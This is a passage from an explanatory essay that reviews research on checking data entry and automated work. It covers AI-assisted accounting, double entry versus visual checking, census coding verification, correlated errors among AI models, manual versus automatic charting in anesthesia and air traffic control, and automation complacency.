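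The firms had chosen to adopt the software, and firms that do so may already be better organized or growing faster. Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge this in their registry entry for *Human + AI in Accounting* and give it as a reason for adding a randomized experiment. The survey has a similar weakness. Nearly all the participants outside the partner company used its software, and only about 10% of the 277 (about 28 people) used AI in their daily routines, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. In a pilot of the experiment, accountants randomly given AI assistance categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The pilot therefore supports the claim about accuracy better than the ledgers do, though only for one task.

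### Who steps in when the software is unsure

The software in the study attached a confidence score to each recommendation. Murray reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept the output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. The juniors also gained less from using AI. Excessive caution may partly explain this, since CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse the software's suggestions.

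More experienced accountants used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which involve deciding what month a cost belongs to. They handed over the routine work and kept the work that needed judgment, as advocates of automation recommend. But accountants in general tended to follow the software when it proposed conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction, and the experiment found that relying on such recommendations could increase the risk of error. A low confidence score helps only if the reviewer knows enough to supply a better answer, and the scores don't help catch mistakes that the software rates with high confidence.

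The seniors had presumably learned to judge transactions before they had AI to sort them. If so, the firms were benefiting from expertise built partly through less automated work. Choi and Xie did not test this, and there are other explanations that don't depend on years of manual entry. Senior accountants know more accounting, have seen more clients and may feel freer to overrule a system their employer has bought. But a junior whose routine entries all go to the software has fewer chances to categorize transactions and learn from mistakes. One open question MIT Sloan lists is how organizations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

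The savings in this year's accounts don't settle that question, because the harm may fall on whoever needs an experienced reviewer ten years from now. An advocate of automation can reply that typing hundreds of invoices is an inefficient way to train anyone. The accounting firm that lost its knowledge of fixed assets rebuilt much of it through workshops and example cases, and a junior could learn the same way before a crisis. An hour of such practice each week would take less than a third of the time the heaviest AI users saved on data entry, but the employer would have to set that hour aside instead of filling it with work for more clients.

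## The case for entering data twice instead of reading it over

Advocates of double entry would rather not depend on a reviewer's skill, although weekly practice might improve a junior accountant's. In double entry, two people type the same record separately, and a computer lists the fields where their versions differ. If one of them mistypes the amount on a caterer's bill, the computer will list that field even if neither typist knows what the caterer usually charges.

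Suppose each of two typists gets 1% of fields wrong, and an error by one doesn't make an error by the other on the same field more likely. Both will then be wrong on 1% of 1% of fields, or one in 10,000. Comparing their entries misses an error only when both type the same wrong value, which is rarer still because two people who mistype $1,250 will usually mistype it differently.

If a single typed version has 100 wrong fields in 10,000, someone who reads it over and notices half of them leaves 50, and someone who notices 90% leaves 10. To leave only one, the reader would have to notice 99%.

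This arithmetic overstates the benefit of double entry. It leaves out the work of settling mismatches, which occur on about 200 fields in 10,000. If the person who settles them picks the wrong value once in every 50, that leaves four errors. The typists' mistakes may also not be independent, because some fields are hard for everyone. If one field in 100 is smudged, and each typist gets half of those wrong but only 0.5% of the rest, each still averages about 1%, but both are wrong on about 25 fields in 10,000. They may well both read a smudged 7 as a 1, and comparing their entries would not catch that error.

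### Experiments with typists

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed each sheet once. Another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper (visual checking). The third typed everything twice and corrected the mismatches (double entry). Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and was not significantly better than typing once without checking. Two-thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how strongly a questionnaire's items correlate with one another. The value was sometimes wrong by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

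The visual checkers had typed the data themselves but were still not good at finding their own mistakes. This is some evidence against the view that typing makes people alert, though the data were questionnaire answers from strangers, which gave the checkers little sense of which answers were normal.

In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) gave 38 students a task closer to the reviewer's. The researchers had already typed 20 sheets, 680 entries in all, and planted errors. Students who compared the screen with the paper left an average of 12.42 errors. Those who watched the screen while an experimenter read the paper aloud left 1.14, and those who retyped the sheets left 0.47. According to the abstract, visual checking left 14 times as many errors, but these averages work out to about 26 times as many as double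 entry and 11 times as many as reading aloud. Only seven students used the reading method, so the small gap between it and double entry could be due to chance.

A larger experiment found a weakness in how people resolve mismatches between the two entries. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) asked 412 students to find planted errors. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method, though it was slower than having one person read the data aloud. But whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the paper original, and some added new errors this way. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, who would have no stake in either version.

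Professional typists are a better guide to office work than students working for course credit. *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003) describes a test at Japan's kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed 560 patient forms once and made errors in 358 of 104,720 fields (0.34%). The registry then compared double entry with the reading method common in Japan, in which one operator reads the typed data aloud and another checks it against the original form. The last column of the table shows each detection rate applied to all 358 errors.

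| Second step | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| A different operator retypes | 88.3% | 42 |
| The same operator retypes | 69.0% | 111 |
| Reading aloud, different operator | 59.5% | 145 |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 39.9% | 215 |

With either method, operators found a smaller share of the errors in their own typing than in a colleague's, by almost 20 percentage points. Having typed a record therefore seems to make copying errors in it harder to find, perhaps because operators misread the same handwriting the same way twice. But retyping one's own records worked better than having a colleague check them by reading aloud, which suggests that entering the data again matters at least as much as having someone else check it.

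The best result also left 42 fields wrong in the registry sample. If two operators each made independent errors in 0.34% of fields, they would both be wrong on only about one field in the whole sample. Either both operators misread the same hard fields or they resolved some mismatches incorrectly. Double entry detected errors better than reading aloud, but it took 74.8 hours instead of 57.9, about 29% longer.

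### What census offices found out about reviewers

National statistics offices have checked more data entry than almost anyone, and much of it was coding, in which a clerk reads a written answer, such as a description of someone's job, and assigns it a category number. Coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years. The traditional way to check such work is dependent verification, in which a second clerk looks at the first clerk's code and decides whether it is right. An assistant who approves a ledger line filled in by software does much the same.

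Statistics Sweden more or less took this method for granted until 1967, according to Lyberg's *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (1986). By then, evaluations at the US Census Bureau had raised doubts about it. To test the method, the agency had three especially skilled coders each independently recode a sample of forms from the 1965 census. It treated the majority's code as correct and called in an expert when all three differed.

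In one part of the sample, the original coders got 19 of 1,147 household relationships wrong, and 9 were still wrong after verification, so the verifiers removed 53% of the errors in an easy item. For a person's industry, which needed a three-digit code, verification reduced the errors in 548 codes from 80 to 53, or by 34%. These figures are probably a little harsh, because the office counted some codes as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had also chosen them. Statistics Sweden adopted the rule of thumb that a verifier who can see the code misses half of the errors.

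Studies at the Census Bureau and the US National Center for Health Statistics, which codes causes of death among other things, found worse results. According to Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, verifiers who could see the first code sometimes accepted as many as 70% of the wrong ones, but they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. This was the opposite of the false alarms in Klein's pension experiments.

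When a verifier checks only a sample, missing half of the errors can greatly increase the chance of accepting a bad batch. Harris considers a plan in which a verifier examines 90 codes from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than seven are wrong. If 14% of the codes are wrong, a perfect verifier would accept the batch about 5% of the time, while one who misses half of the errors would accept it 71% of the time. A manager who spot-checks approved invoices could be falsely reassured in the same way about a ledger with many errors.

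Lyberg concludes that the more accurate coders should make the first entry and the less accurate ones should check it. Offices usually did the reverse. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 10% of cases and another in 20%, and verifiers from either group find half of the errors. Then 10% of cases stay wrong if the weaker group makes the first entry, but only 5% if the stronger group does. Statistics Sweden considered swapping the groups for two censuses, but met what Lyberg calls psychological resistance among management. By the same reasoning, whichever of the software and the assistant makes fewer errors should make the first entry. This reasoning depends on verifiers of different ability having similar detection rates, which Lyberg thought the Swedish evaluations supported.

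The other remedy was to hide the first code from the other coders. For its 1960 census, the US had three people code the same cases independently and accepted any code that at least two of them chose. In 1970 the US and Sweden saved labor by starting with two coders and adding a third only if they disagreed, but this was still too expensive for Sweden to use for its whole census. By 1986, independent verification had more or less replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden.

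The health statistics center went from three coders to two in 1982. This change and smaller samples together cut the staff time it spent measuring the quality of its medical coding by 75%. But the smaller samples also raised the chance that a batch of death records with 10% of its codes wrong would pass, from almost zero to about 30%.

### When the right entry is a matter of judgment

Someone who copies $1,250 from an invoice can check the figure against it, but a coder who reads a vague job description may find two categories that both seem to fit. Lyberg reports cases in which coders who received the same descriptions a second time coded more than 10% of them differently. A mismatch between two coders therefore doesn't always mean that one was careless.

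Harris concludes that dependent verification does better on simple items such as sex, age and place of birth, and that medical coding, which takes long training, needs independent verification. The Swedish detection rates of 53% for household relationship and 34% for industry fit this conclusion. A likely reason is that verifiers who see a defensible code let it stand, even if they would have chosen another. An assistant could likewise accept the software's choice when it has filed a catering bill under staff training.

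Agreement between coders is good but imperfect evidence that a code is right, even for hard items. In a study of death records that Harris describes, a code that all three coders chose independently was right 98.5% of the time, while a code that only two of them chose was right slightly less than 80% of the time. Lyberg cites tests in which between 0.7% and 1.8% of the occupation codes that coders agreed on were wrong, according to the one expert who judged them.

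A majority of coders can also be wrong because they all skipped the same instruction. In an example Lyberg takes from Harris, the coding manual gives a certain diagnosis the code 111, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote the one who reads on, and the office will record an error against the careful coder. When US health officials tested whether poor coders make good ones look worse in this way, they found no effect overall. Lyberg thought it must still happen occasionally.

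Sometimes the category list causes the errors. In Sweden's labor force survey, only about 24% of the errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault, and most came from the list itself or the aids for using it. For the 1975 census, the statistics office merged categories that coders could not tell apart, such as chemists and physicists. If an office's ledger has separate accounts for "training" and "staff development", any two assistants will produce mismatches, and merging the accounts would help more than asking a third assistant.

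### Trials in which the second version added little

Extracting data from medical articles also takes judgment, and here independent work has shown only a small advantage. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, two by each of three methods. When both people extracted the data independently and then resolved their differences, 15% of the items were wrong. When one extracted and the other verified, 16% were wrong. When the extractor also used software that linked each item to its place in the article, 17% were wrong.

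Independent extraction took 46 minutes longer per article than verification with the software, which took 20 minutes longer than ordinary verification. Compared with ordinary verification, independent extraction therefore gained about one percentage point for an extra 66 minutes per article. The researchers concluded that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

The high error rate partly explains this. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the plan for the trial, cites an estimate that one person working alone gets about 30% of items wrong. At that rate, two people whose errors were independent would both be wrong on 9% of items, and they would disagree on many others, any of which they could settle wrongly. A reader who caught 70% of one person's errors would also leave 9% of items wrong. Double entry has a much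 larger advantage when errors are rare, as in typing from a form. If two people each got 1% of items wrong independently, both would be wrong on only 0.01%.

Other studies of extraction found a larger difference, though still far smaller than in the typing experiments. In *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*, by Buscemi and colleagues, extraction by one person with a verifier produced 21.7% more errors than independent extraction by two people but took 36.1% less time. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review that covers the experiment, reports that double extraction took 49 minutes longer and that the choice of method barely changed the combined estimates of how well the treatments worked.

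Checking such data a second time does not remove all the errors either. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* reports a randomized trial in which the error rates per study were about 65% for drug trials and 60% for other trials, and still 45% and 40% after double-checking. The 2025 comparison of Claude with human extractors did not test whether a second, independent extraction would have removed more of the errors.

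People working independently can even be less accurate than people who see earlier work. Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research, normally has several people do each task separately and then combines their answers by computer. In *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues compared two methods of transcribing handwritten letters from the American anti-slavery movement. Some volunteers transcribed each line independently, while others could see, accept or edit what earlier volunteers had written. The volunteers who saw earlier versions came closer to an expert's transcription on 14 of 19 test pages, and the independent volunteers came closer on four, with one tie.

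The largest gaps came from how the computer merged the independent versions. On pages that mixed handwriting with small print, it grouped text from different lines together. In another case, inconsistent spacing around a crossed-out word led it to produce a line with the name Angelina twice, once misspelled, and to rate the line as complete. The comparison was also not quite fair, because volunteers who had not logged in always went to the independent group and may have been more casual. Still, a second version helps only if someone can line it up with the first, which is easy for an amount or a date but much harder for a free description of what a payment was for.

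### Mistakes that both versions share

A second typist doubles the labor of entry, but a second run of software costs very little, so an office could have two AI models read every invoice and have staff check only those where the readings differ. This works less well the more often both models make the same mistake, because staff would not see those errors.

Software engineers faced this question long before AI could write programs. If separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority's answer, one team's bug should do no harm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this idea with 27 versions of a program, written from one specification by programmers at two universities. Each version was very reliable, but across a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have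 if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. Two or more of the 48 AI-written programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. The invoice with a subtotal, a total and a balance due is difficult in the same way. The extra versions still helped: single programs failed an average of 387 tests, while groups of three that decided by majority failed an average of 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

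Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and larger again when both models were accurate. Using the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get two independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten AI models judging other models' answers provided only as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

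*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only a minority of models gave, while double entry would treat the disagreement as a mismatch and send it to a person. However, 15 models will disagree often, and someone has to review every disagreement.

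Shared mistakes are more likely on multiple-choice questions than in an open amount field, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. The evidence on data extraction is thinner and mixed. Comparing Gartlehner's two runs of Claude would have exposed nearly all of the errors, because the two runs rarely had errors in the same place. But reviewing only the disagreements between EviSearch's agents left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

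Entering data repeatedly doesn't catch errors in the source. Lyberg imagines a dentist who writes "brain surgeon" on the census form. A coder who enters the number for brain surgeon has made no error by the office's definition, and a second coder will enter the same number. Two typists will also agree on the duplicate invoice and the impossible meeting, because both will copy what is written.

This makes a large difference in the invented month from earlier, when an assistant made 40 typing errors and the supplier sent eight duplicate bills. If a colleague retyped everything and caught 88.3% of the typing errors, as at the transplant registry, about five would remain. Comparing the two versions would reveal none of the duplicates, so the ledger would contain 13 anomalies, only one fewer than software with a reviewer left. But people doing double entry also read every bill as they type. If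 they noticed six of the eight duplicates, as the typist in that example did, only seven anomalies would remain.

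## Whether people who write the record themselves notice more

Nobody has yet shown that people who type bills would notice six duplicates out of eight. Researchers have tested the idea behind that figure most directly in anesthesia and air traffic control, where people used to keep a running record by hand and software later took over much of the writing. Because the rest of the job stayed the same, an experimenter can have some people write the record while others leave it to a machine, and compare how much each group notices about the patient or the traffic. If Hopkin and the critics of automatic charting were right, the people who write should notice more.

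### A simulated amputation

Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, tested 20 anesthetists at a hospital in Hong Kong. They randomly assigned half to chart on paper and half to use software that copied the vital signs from the monitors. Each anesthetist then took over a simulated emergency amputation, with a mannequin as the patient and hospital staff playing the surgeon and nurses. The 45-minute simulation had a quiet start, then pain from the tourniquet, the release of the tourniquet and bleeding, and then another quiet stretch.

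Six times during the operation, a nurse made the sound of suction tubing, which anesthetists often take as a sign of blood loss. The researchers had predicted that the software group would miss more of these sounds, but both groups detected an average of 3.4 out of six.

The software group did better on other measures. They rated their workload at 34.2 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for the paper group. They spent 26% of the time that the researchers could classify on entering data, compared with 34% for the paper group. On a 15-item checklist of completeness, the median record scored 100% with the software and 75% on paper. The lowest software score (93%) was higher than the highest paper score (87%).

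Head-mounted cameras showed the paper group turning back and forth between the monitor and the chart. The case for manual entry relies on the fact that copying readings forces people to look at them, but the study tested attention with a sound from suction tubing. Copying a blood pressure may help people notice blood pressures without helping them hear the tubing.

The researchers also measured situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. During the operation they phoned the anesthetists and asked nine questions, such as what the patient's normal blood pressure was, why the pressure had fallen, and what would happen to the patient's carbon dioxide level if nobody intervened. The median score was eight out of nine in both groups, which left little room for either to do better. The lowest score was six with the software and seven on paper.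 Tse and colleagues called the result inconclusive. They calculated a statistical power of only 0.13, meaning an experiment of this size would detect a real difference as small as the one they saw about 13% of the time.

They were less cautious about the suction sounds, and concluded that the software brings its benefits "without compromising vigilance". But that result also came from ten people per group, and individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 30 points in favor of paper to 30 points in favor of software. Even if anesthetists in general detected 70% of the sounds when charting on paper and 45% when using software, two groups of ten might still tie.

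Memory research suggests that typing would raise the share of duplicates caught from 25% to 29%. An experiment like this has almost no chance of detecting a benefit that small. With scores this variable, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

The comparison may also have put the paper group at a disadvantage. Junior anesthetists at the hospital train only on the software, so the paper group had to learn to chart by hand for the experiment. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the group's workload and made its members less vigilant. An assistant who has typed invoices for ten years would not have this disadvantage.

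### Surprise questions in real operations

Researchers have found no clear advantage for handwriting in real operations either. For *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time* (1995), Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues filmed 66 operations, 37 with handwritten charts and 29 with an automatic record keeper. In 55 of them, a physician walked in unannounced, asked the anesthetist to turn away from the monitors, and asked for the current values of eight measurements, such as vital signs. An answer counted as right if it was close enough to the monitor's reading for clinical purposes. The method of record keeping made no significant difference.

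The automatic system did not save much work either. Anesthetists spent 14.1% of the operation on the record when they wrote it and 12.4% when they used the machine, a difference that could be due to chance. Allard and colleagues blamed poor design, because dealing with the machine took up the time saved on writing. Since the automatic group was still busy with the record, the study is weak evidence about people who only have to approve one.

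Weinger, Herndon and Gaba (1997), in *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution*, randomly chose electronic or handwritten records before each of 20 heart bypass operations. They timed how long the anesthesia resident took to respond to a randomly timed alarm light. Response times did not differ significantly between the two methods, but they averaged 57 seconds before the patient had a breathing tube and 31 seconds afterwards. The test could therefore detect a large change in how much attention people had to spare, although ten operations per method are too few to detect a small one.

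In 16 of the 20 operations, nobody wrote anything by hand before the breathing tube was in. People who keep a record by hand may put it off when they are busiest, which is when an extra look at the readings could be most useful. Once the tube was in, residents with electronic records spent less time on the record and more time watching the monitors and talking to the senior doctor.

The choice of signal affects what such a test measures. Loeb (1995), in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*, had ten anesthesia residents watch for a signal during operations and press a button when they saw it. In some operations the signal was a 10 on a display with no medical meaning. In others it was a systolic blood pressure of 444, an absurdly high value. Response times to the meaningless number were related to how much the residents watched the monitor, while response times to the blood pressure were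 related to how heavy their workload felt. In both cases the residents knew exactly what to look for, whereas an assistant who spots a duplicate bill has to think of the possibility unprompted.

The largest study comes closest to the claim about offices because it tested memory for past values. Davis, Green and colleagues (2012), in *Anesthesia recordkeeping*, asked 214 nurse anesthetists for ten values during real operations, including the highest and lowest heart rate and blood pressure, the lowest oxygen level and the total volume of fluid. The 108 nurses who charted by hand had presumably written down many of these numbers themselves, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the 106 who used computers.

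If each nurse counts as an independent observation, a study of this size has a good chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a third of the smallest gap the Hong Kong experiment could reliably detect. But the researchers did not assign the methods at random. Two of the four hospitals used paper and two used computers, so easier operations at the computerized hospitals, for example, could hide a benefit of writing. Davis and colleagues did check that the nurses had similar backgrounds.

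The article is based on Davis's dissertation, *Anesthesia Recordkeeping* (2011), in which some of the nurses also watched a film on the benefits and limitations of each method. The film had no significant effect on how accurately they recalled the values.

### Controllers who could not touch their strips

Vortac and colleagues tested a more extreme change than any the aviation authorities had planned. Their 20 participants taught at the academy of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, and had an average of 6.7 years' experience controlling high-altitude traffic. Ten used normal flight strips and made an average of 127 marks on them in a simulation of about 30 minutes. For the other ten, the researchers glued the strip holders together, showed only 4 of the usual 31 fields (call sign, aircraft type, assigned altitude and route), and did not let the controllers write on or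 move the strips. Both groups could still look up flight plans on a computer.

After 16 minutes, the researchers paused the simulation, had the controllers turn away from the radar, and tested their memory. The controllers then looked at the radar again and drew the path they expected each aircraft to follow over the next ten minutes. The last two rows of the table compare those drawings with what the controllers did when the simulation resumed.

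| Measure | Normal strips | Fixed strips |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft placed on a map from memory | 63% | 75% |
| Aircraft placed with the right call sign | 30% | 44% |
| Altitudes recalled for aircraft on the radar | 23% | 25% |
| Turns the controller had foreseen | 52% | 80% |
| Flights turned despite no turn in the plan | 65% | 24% |

The differences in recall could be due to chance, but they do not suggest that writing helped. Both groups remembered little of the flight data, perhaps because they could normally just look at it. The recall test also covered details that the printer had put on the strips, such as the aircraft type and the altitude on entering the airspace, so it could have missed a benefit to remembering the changes that controllers wrote down themselves.

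The clearest result concerned requests that had to wait. Three times, a pilot asked for something, such as a lower altitude, before reaching the controller's airspace. The controller had to tell the pilot to stand by, and then had to remember the request later. Controllers with normal strips could use them as reminders, yet they granted fewer of the requests than controllers who could not touch theirs. Vortac and colleagues suggest that the second group, freed from paperwork, had more attention to spare and could take a more strategic view of the traffic.

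Their own data give little support to the first part of that explanation. When a neighboring control center phoned, controllers with fixed strips took an average of 27.7 seconds to answer, and the others took 23.1. The gap could be due to chance, but people with more attention to spare should have answered sooner.

The planning result favors the fixed strips, because controllers using them had planned 16 of the 20 turns they later ordered, while those using normal strips had planned 14 of 27. But a controller can also score well on this measure by ordering few unplanned turns. Where they had planned no turn, controllers with normal strips ordered one for 13 of 20 flights, and those with fixed strips for 4 of 17. The controllers with normal strips may have planned badly, or they may have noticed sooner that a flight needed a new route.

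An earlier simulation with the same people fits the second reading. When it ended, an expert counted the changes that each aircraft still needed, and controllers with fixed strips had 1.1 more route changes left to make. The differences for altitude and speed were not significant, and neither was the combined test of all three. Still, this result comes closest in the experiment to showing that people who work on the record by hand act sooner when something needs changing. Vortac and colleagues thought the possible delay should be taken seriously because small lapses can be catastrophic in air traffic control. They added that the fixed strips were new to everyone who used them, and that this could also explain the delay.

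### Looking up what they had not written down

In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996), twenty controllers from the Atlanta center each handled one 25-minute simulation with strips and one with only a notepad. They wrote little on the notepad, and four wrote nothing. Instead, they called up an average of 22.4 flight plans on the computer, compared with 5.8 when they had strips.

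These searches probably explain why they took longer to grant pilots' requests (34.9 seconds instead of 24.0). In the earlier experiment, controllers without normal strips tended to be quicker, but those requests had to wait anyway and some of the flight data was still on display. Without strips, the Atlanta controllers also watched the radar for about 19 of the 25 minutes, compared with 14 when they had strips. Neither an expert's ratings of their performance nor their own ratings of their workload differed significantly with and without strips.

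An assistant who did not type last month's bill can search for it in much the same way, but may have no reason to. A pilot's request for a new route prompts the controller to check the flight plan, whereas nothing in a well-made duplicate invoice prompts the assistant to check the files.

Zingale, Gromelski and Stein (1992), researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration's technical center, tested note-writing separately in *Preliminary studies of planning and flight strip use*. They trained aviation students on a PC-based air traffic simulator. Students who wrote more on their flight strips tended to perform better and remember more of the commands they had given. But the students decided how much to write, and the more capable ones may have written more.

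An experiment can rule out that explanation. *Influence of Individual Experience and Flight Strips on Air Traffic Controller Memory* (Zingale, Gromelski and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which eight controllers used the same simulator twice, once writing on their strips and once not. The strips they could write on also had arrows marking arrivals and departures. The researchers covered the screen without warning, removed the strips, and asked where each aircraft was and what command it had last received. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

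The results for altitude suggest that writing may help memory. The screen showed an aircraft's current altitude but not the altitude the controller had assigned, so the controller had to remember the assigned altitude or write it down. Controllers wrote down about 89% of altitude changes but only 4% of turns, which they could see on the screen. When the last command was an altitude change, they recalled it 73% of the time if they were allowed to write and 56% if they weren't. With eight people and only a handful of such commands each, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. But if writing does help memory, we would expect to see the effect with information that isn't displayed anywhere else.

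Controllers with little video game experience did significantly better overall when they could write, while experienced players did about equally well either way. The researchers divided the eight controllers into these groups only after finding that gaming experience correlated with better scores when controllers could not write, so a larger sample might not show the same pattern. If the pattern is real, writing may help most when people are still struggling with an unfamiliar system.

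The controllers also complained that they could not remember call signs as well as they did at work. They recalled 82% of the call signs on average, and one recalled only 20%. At work they say the call sign aloud with every instruction, but in the simulator they selected the aircraft with the arrow keys. An assistant who picks a supplier from a menu may have similar trouble remembering the name, even though the entry counts as manual.

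Many controllers believe marking strips helps them. For *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2001) arranged about 220 hours of live traffic observation at five centers. In a first round of interviews, they asked 186 controllers about a particular mark or other action on a strip, and 84% named some benefit beyond following the rules. In a second round, controllers rated help with memory and communication as the greatest benefits of the most important marks.

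One statement that controllers rated was that a mark let them refer to information they would otherwise have had to remember. Such a mark helps because the controller doesn't have to remember the information, whereas the case for typing assumes that people remember what they enter. Controllers can misjudge what the strips do for them. In Atlanta, several felt that they had less time to watch the radar without strips, but they spent nearly five minutes more watching it.

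Durso and colleagues nevertheless make the fair objection that short simulations like these may not include the situations in which marking is essential. After studying a team of controllers in Paris for four months, Mackay was similarly cautious, writing in *Is Paper Safer?* that "we do not know enough to simply get rid of paper strips".

### From the monitor to the invoice

These studies make it unlikely that writing a record makes people much more alert in general. A large effect should have shown up in the recall scores of 214 nurses, but it did not. Controllers who could not write also remembered waiting requests better than those who could. A modest benefit is still possible, because most of the other experiments were too small to detect one.

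Most of these studies would also have missed a benefit that takes months to develop. The simulations lasted 45 minutes or less, and the participants already had years of training. Anesthetists know what a normal blood pressure is before they start charting an operation, but an assistant may have no way of learning what a caterer normally charges except from the caterer's invoices. Short sessions were less of a problem for the nurses, whose hospitals used one method routinely, but they too had learned elsewhere what was normal.

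The more important difference is that everyone in these experiments still had another way to see the facts after they stopped writing them down. Anesthetists with automatic charting still had the monitor in front of them, and they had every reason to watch it because the patient's life may depend on it. Controllers without strips still had the radar and could call up a flight plan.

An assistant who stops typing invoices may no longer see what the supplier is asking for, because the invoice is often the only evidence of it. These findings therefore don't count against the simplest argument for typing, which is that it makes the assistant look at the invoice. Anything else that gets the assistant to read the invoice should help in the same way.

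The experiments also tested attention to the patient or the traffic. None of these studies planted a wrong value in the record to see who would catch it, and Tse and colleagues checked their records for completeness, not accuracy. Suppose a surgeon leans on the blood pressure cuff and the monitor displays a false reading. Software may copy it into the chart, while someone writing by hand might question it. But that person might also leave out a genuine reading because it looked odd. According to Reich, Wood and colleagues, in *Arterial blood pressure and heart rate discrepancies*, earlier studies had suggested that handwritten anesthesia records were less accurate than computerized ones, though they had weaknesses such as small samples.

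Newer systems in air traffic control look more like office software. Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*, note that electronic replacements for paper strips tend to increase controllers' workload. Developers have therefore built software that recognizes controllers' spoken instructions and enters them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reports in *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control* that such software cut the required typing by more than half in tests in 2022. *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (2023) examines how these prefilled entries affect safety and controllers' performance.

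Controllers have an advantage in checking these entries because they have just spoken the instruction and know what the entry should be. An assistant who approves an invoice has that advantage only if they placed the order or agreed the price with the supplier.

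## Whether people watch reliable automation less closely

An assistant who approves ledger lines watches software do the work and steps in when it goes wrong, which is a different job from that of the anesthetists and controllers in those experiments. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the early 1990s, mostly in flight simulators. They make the automation fail on purpose and count how often people notice.

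### Watching the gauges while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine detected system malfunctions but missed some, which participants were supposed to catch.

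For some people, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either seven in eight or slightly more than half. For others, its reliability switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, while people with variable reliability caught about four-fifths.

Some people in the constant condition used an automated routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. People seem to watch automation less closely when its reliability is steady, even if that reliability is fairly low.

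When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but stopped looking for them when they had other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

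This complicates the case for automation, because employers buy the software largely to free assistants for more valuable work. An assistant who approves invoices between phone calls resembles the people who steered while monitoring, while one who sets aside an hour only to review invoices is more like those who just monitored.

Even the better routine in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight, a far higher failure rate than that of good office software. The results show that people can become inattentive to a system that fails often, but the experiment did not measure how often people catch the errors of software that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong.

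### Missing warnings and wrong advice

A low detection rate doesn't prove that automation made people less watchful, because the failures might have been hard to see. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) addressed this by including people who had no automation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the ordinary instruments, which everyone could see, were always right.

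Sometimes the aid gave no warning of an event that needed a response. People with the aid responded to about 59% of these events, while people with only the instruments responded to about 97%, so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching the instruments. Missing an event in this way is called an omission error. At other times the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and people followed the bad advice about 65% of the time, which is called a commission error.

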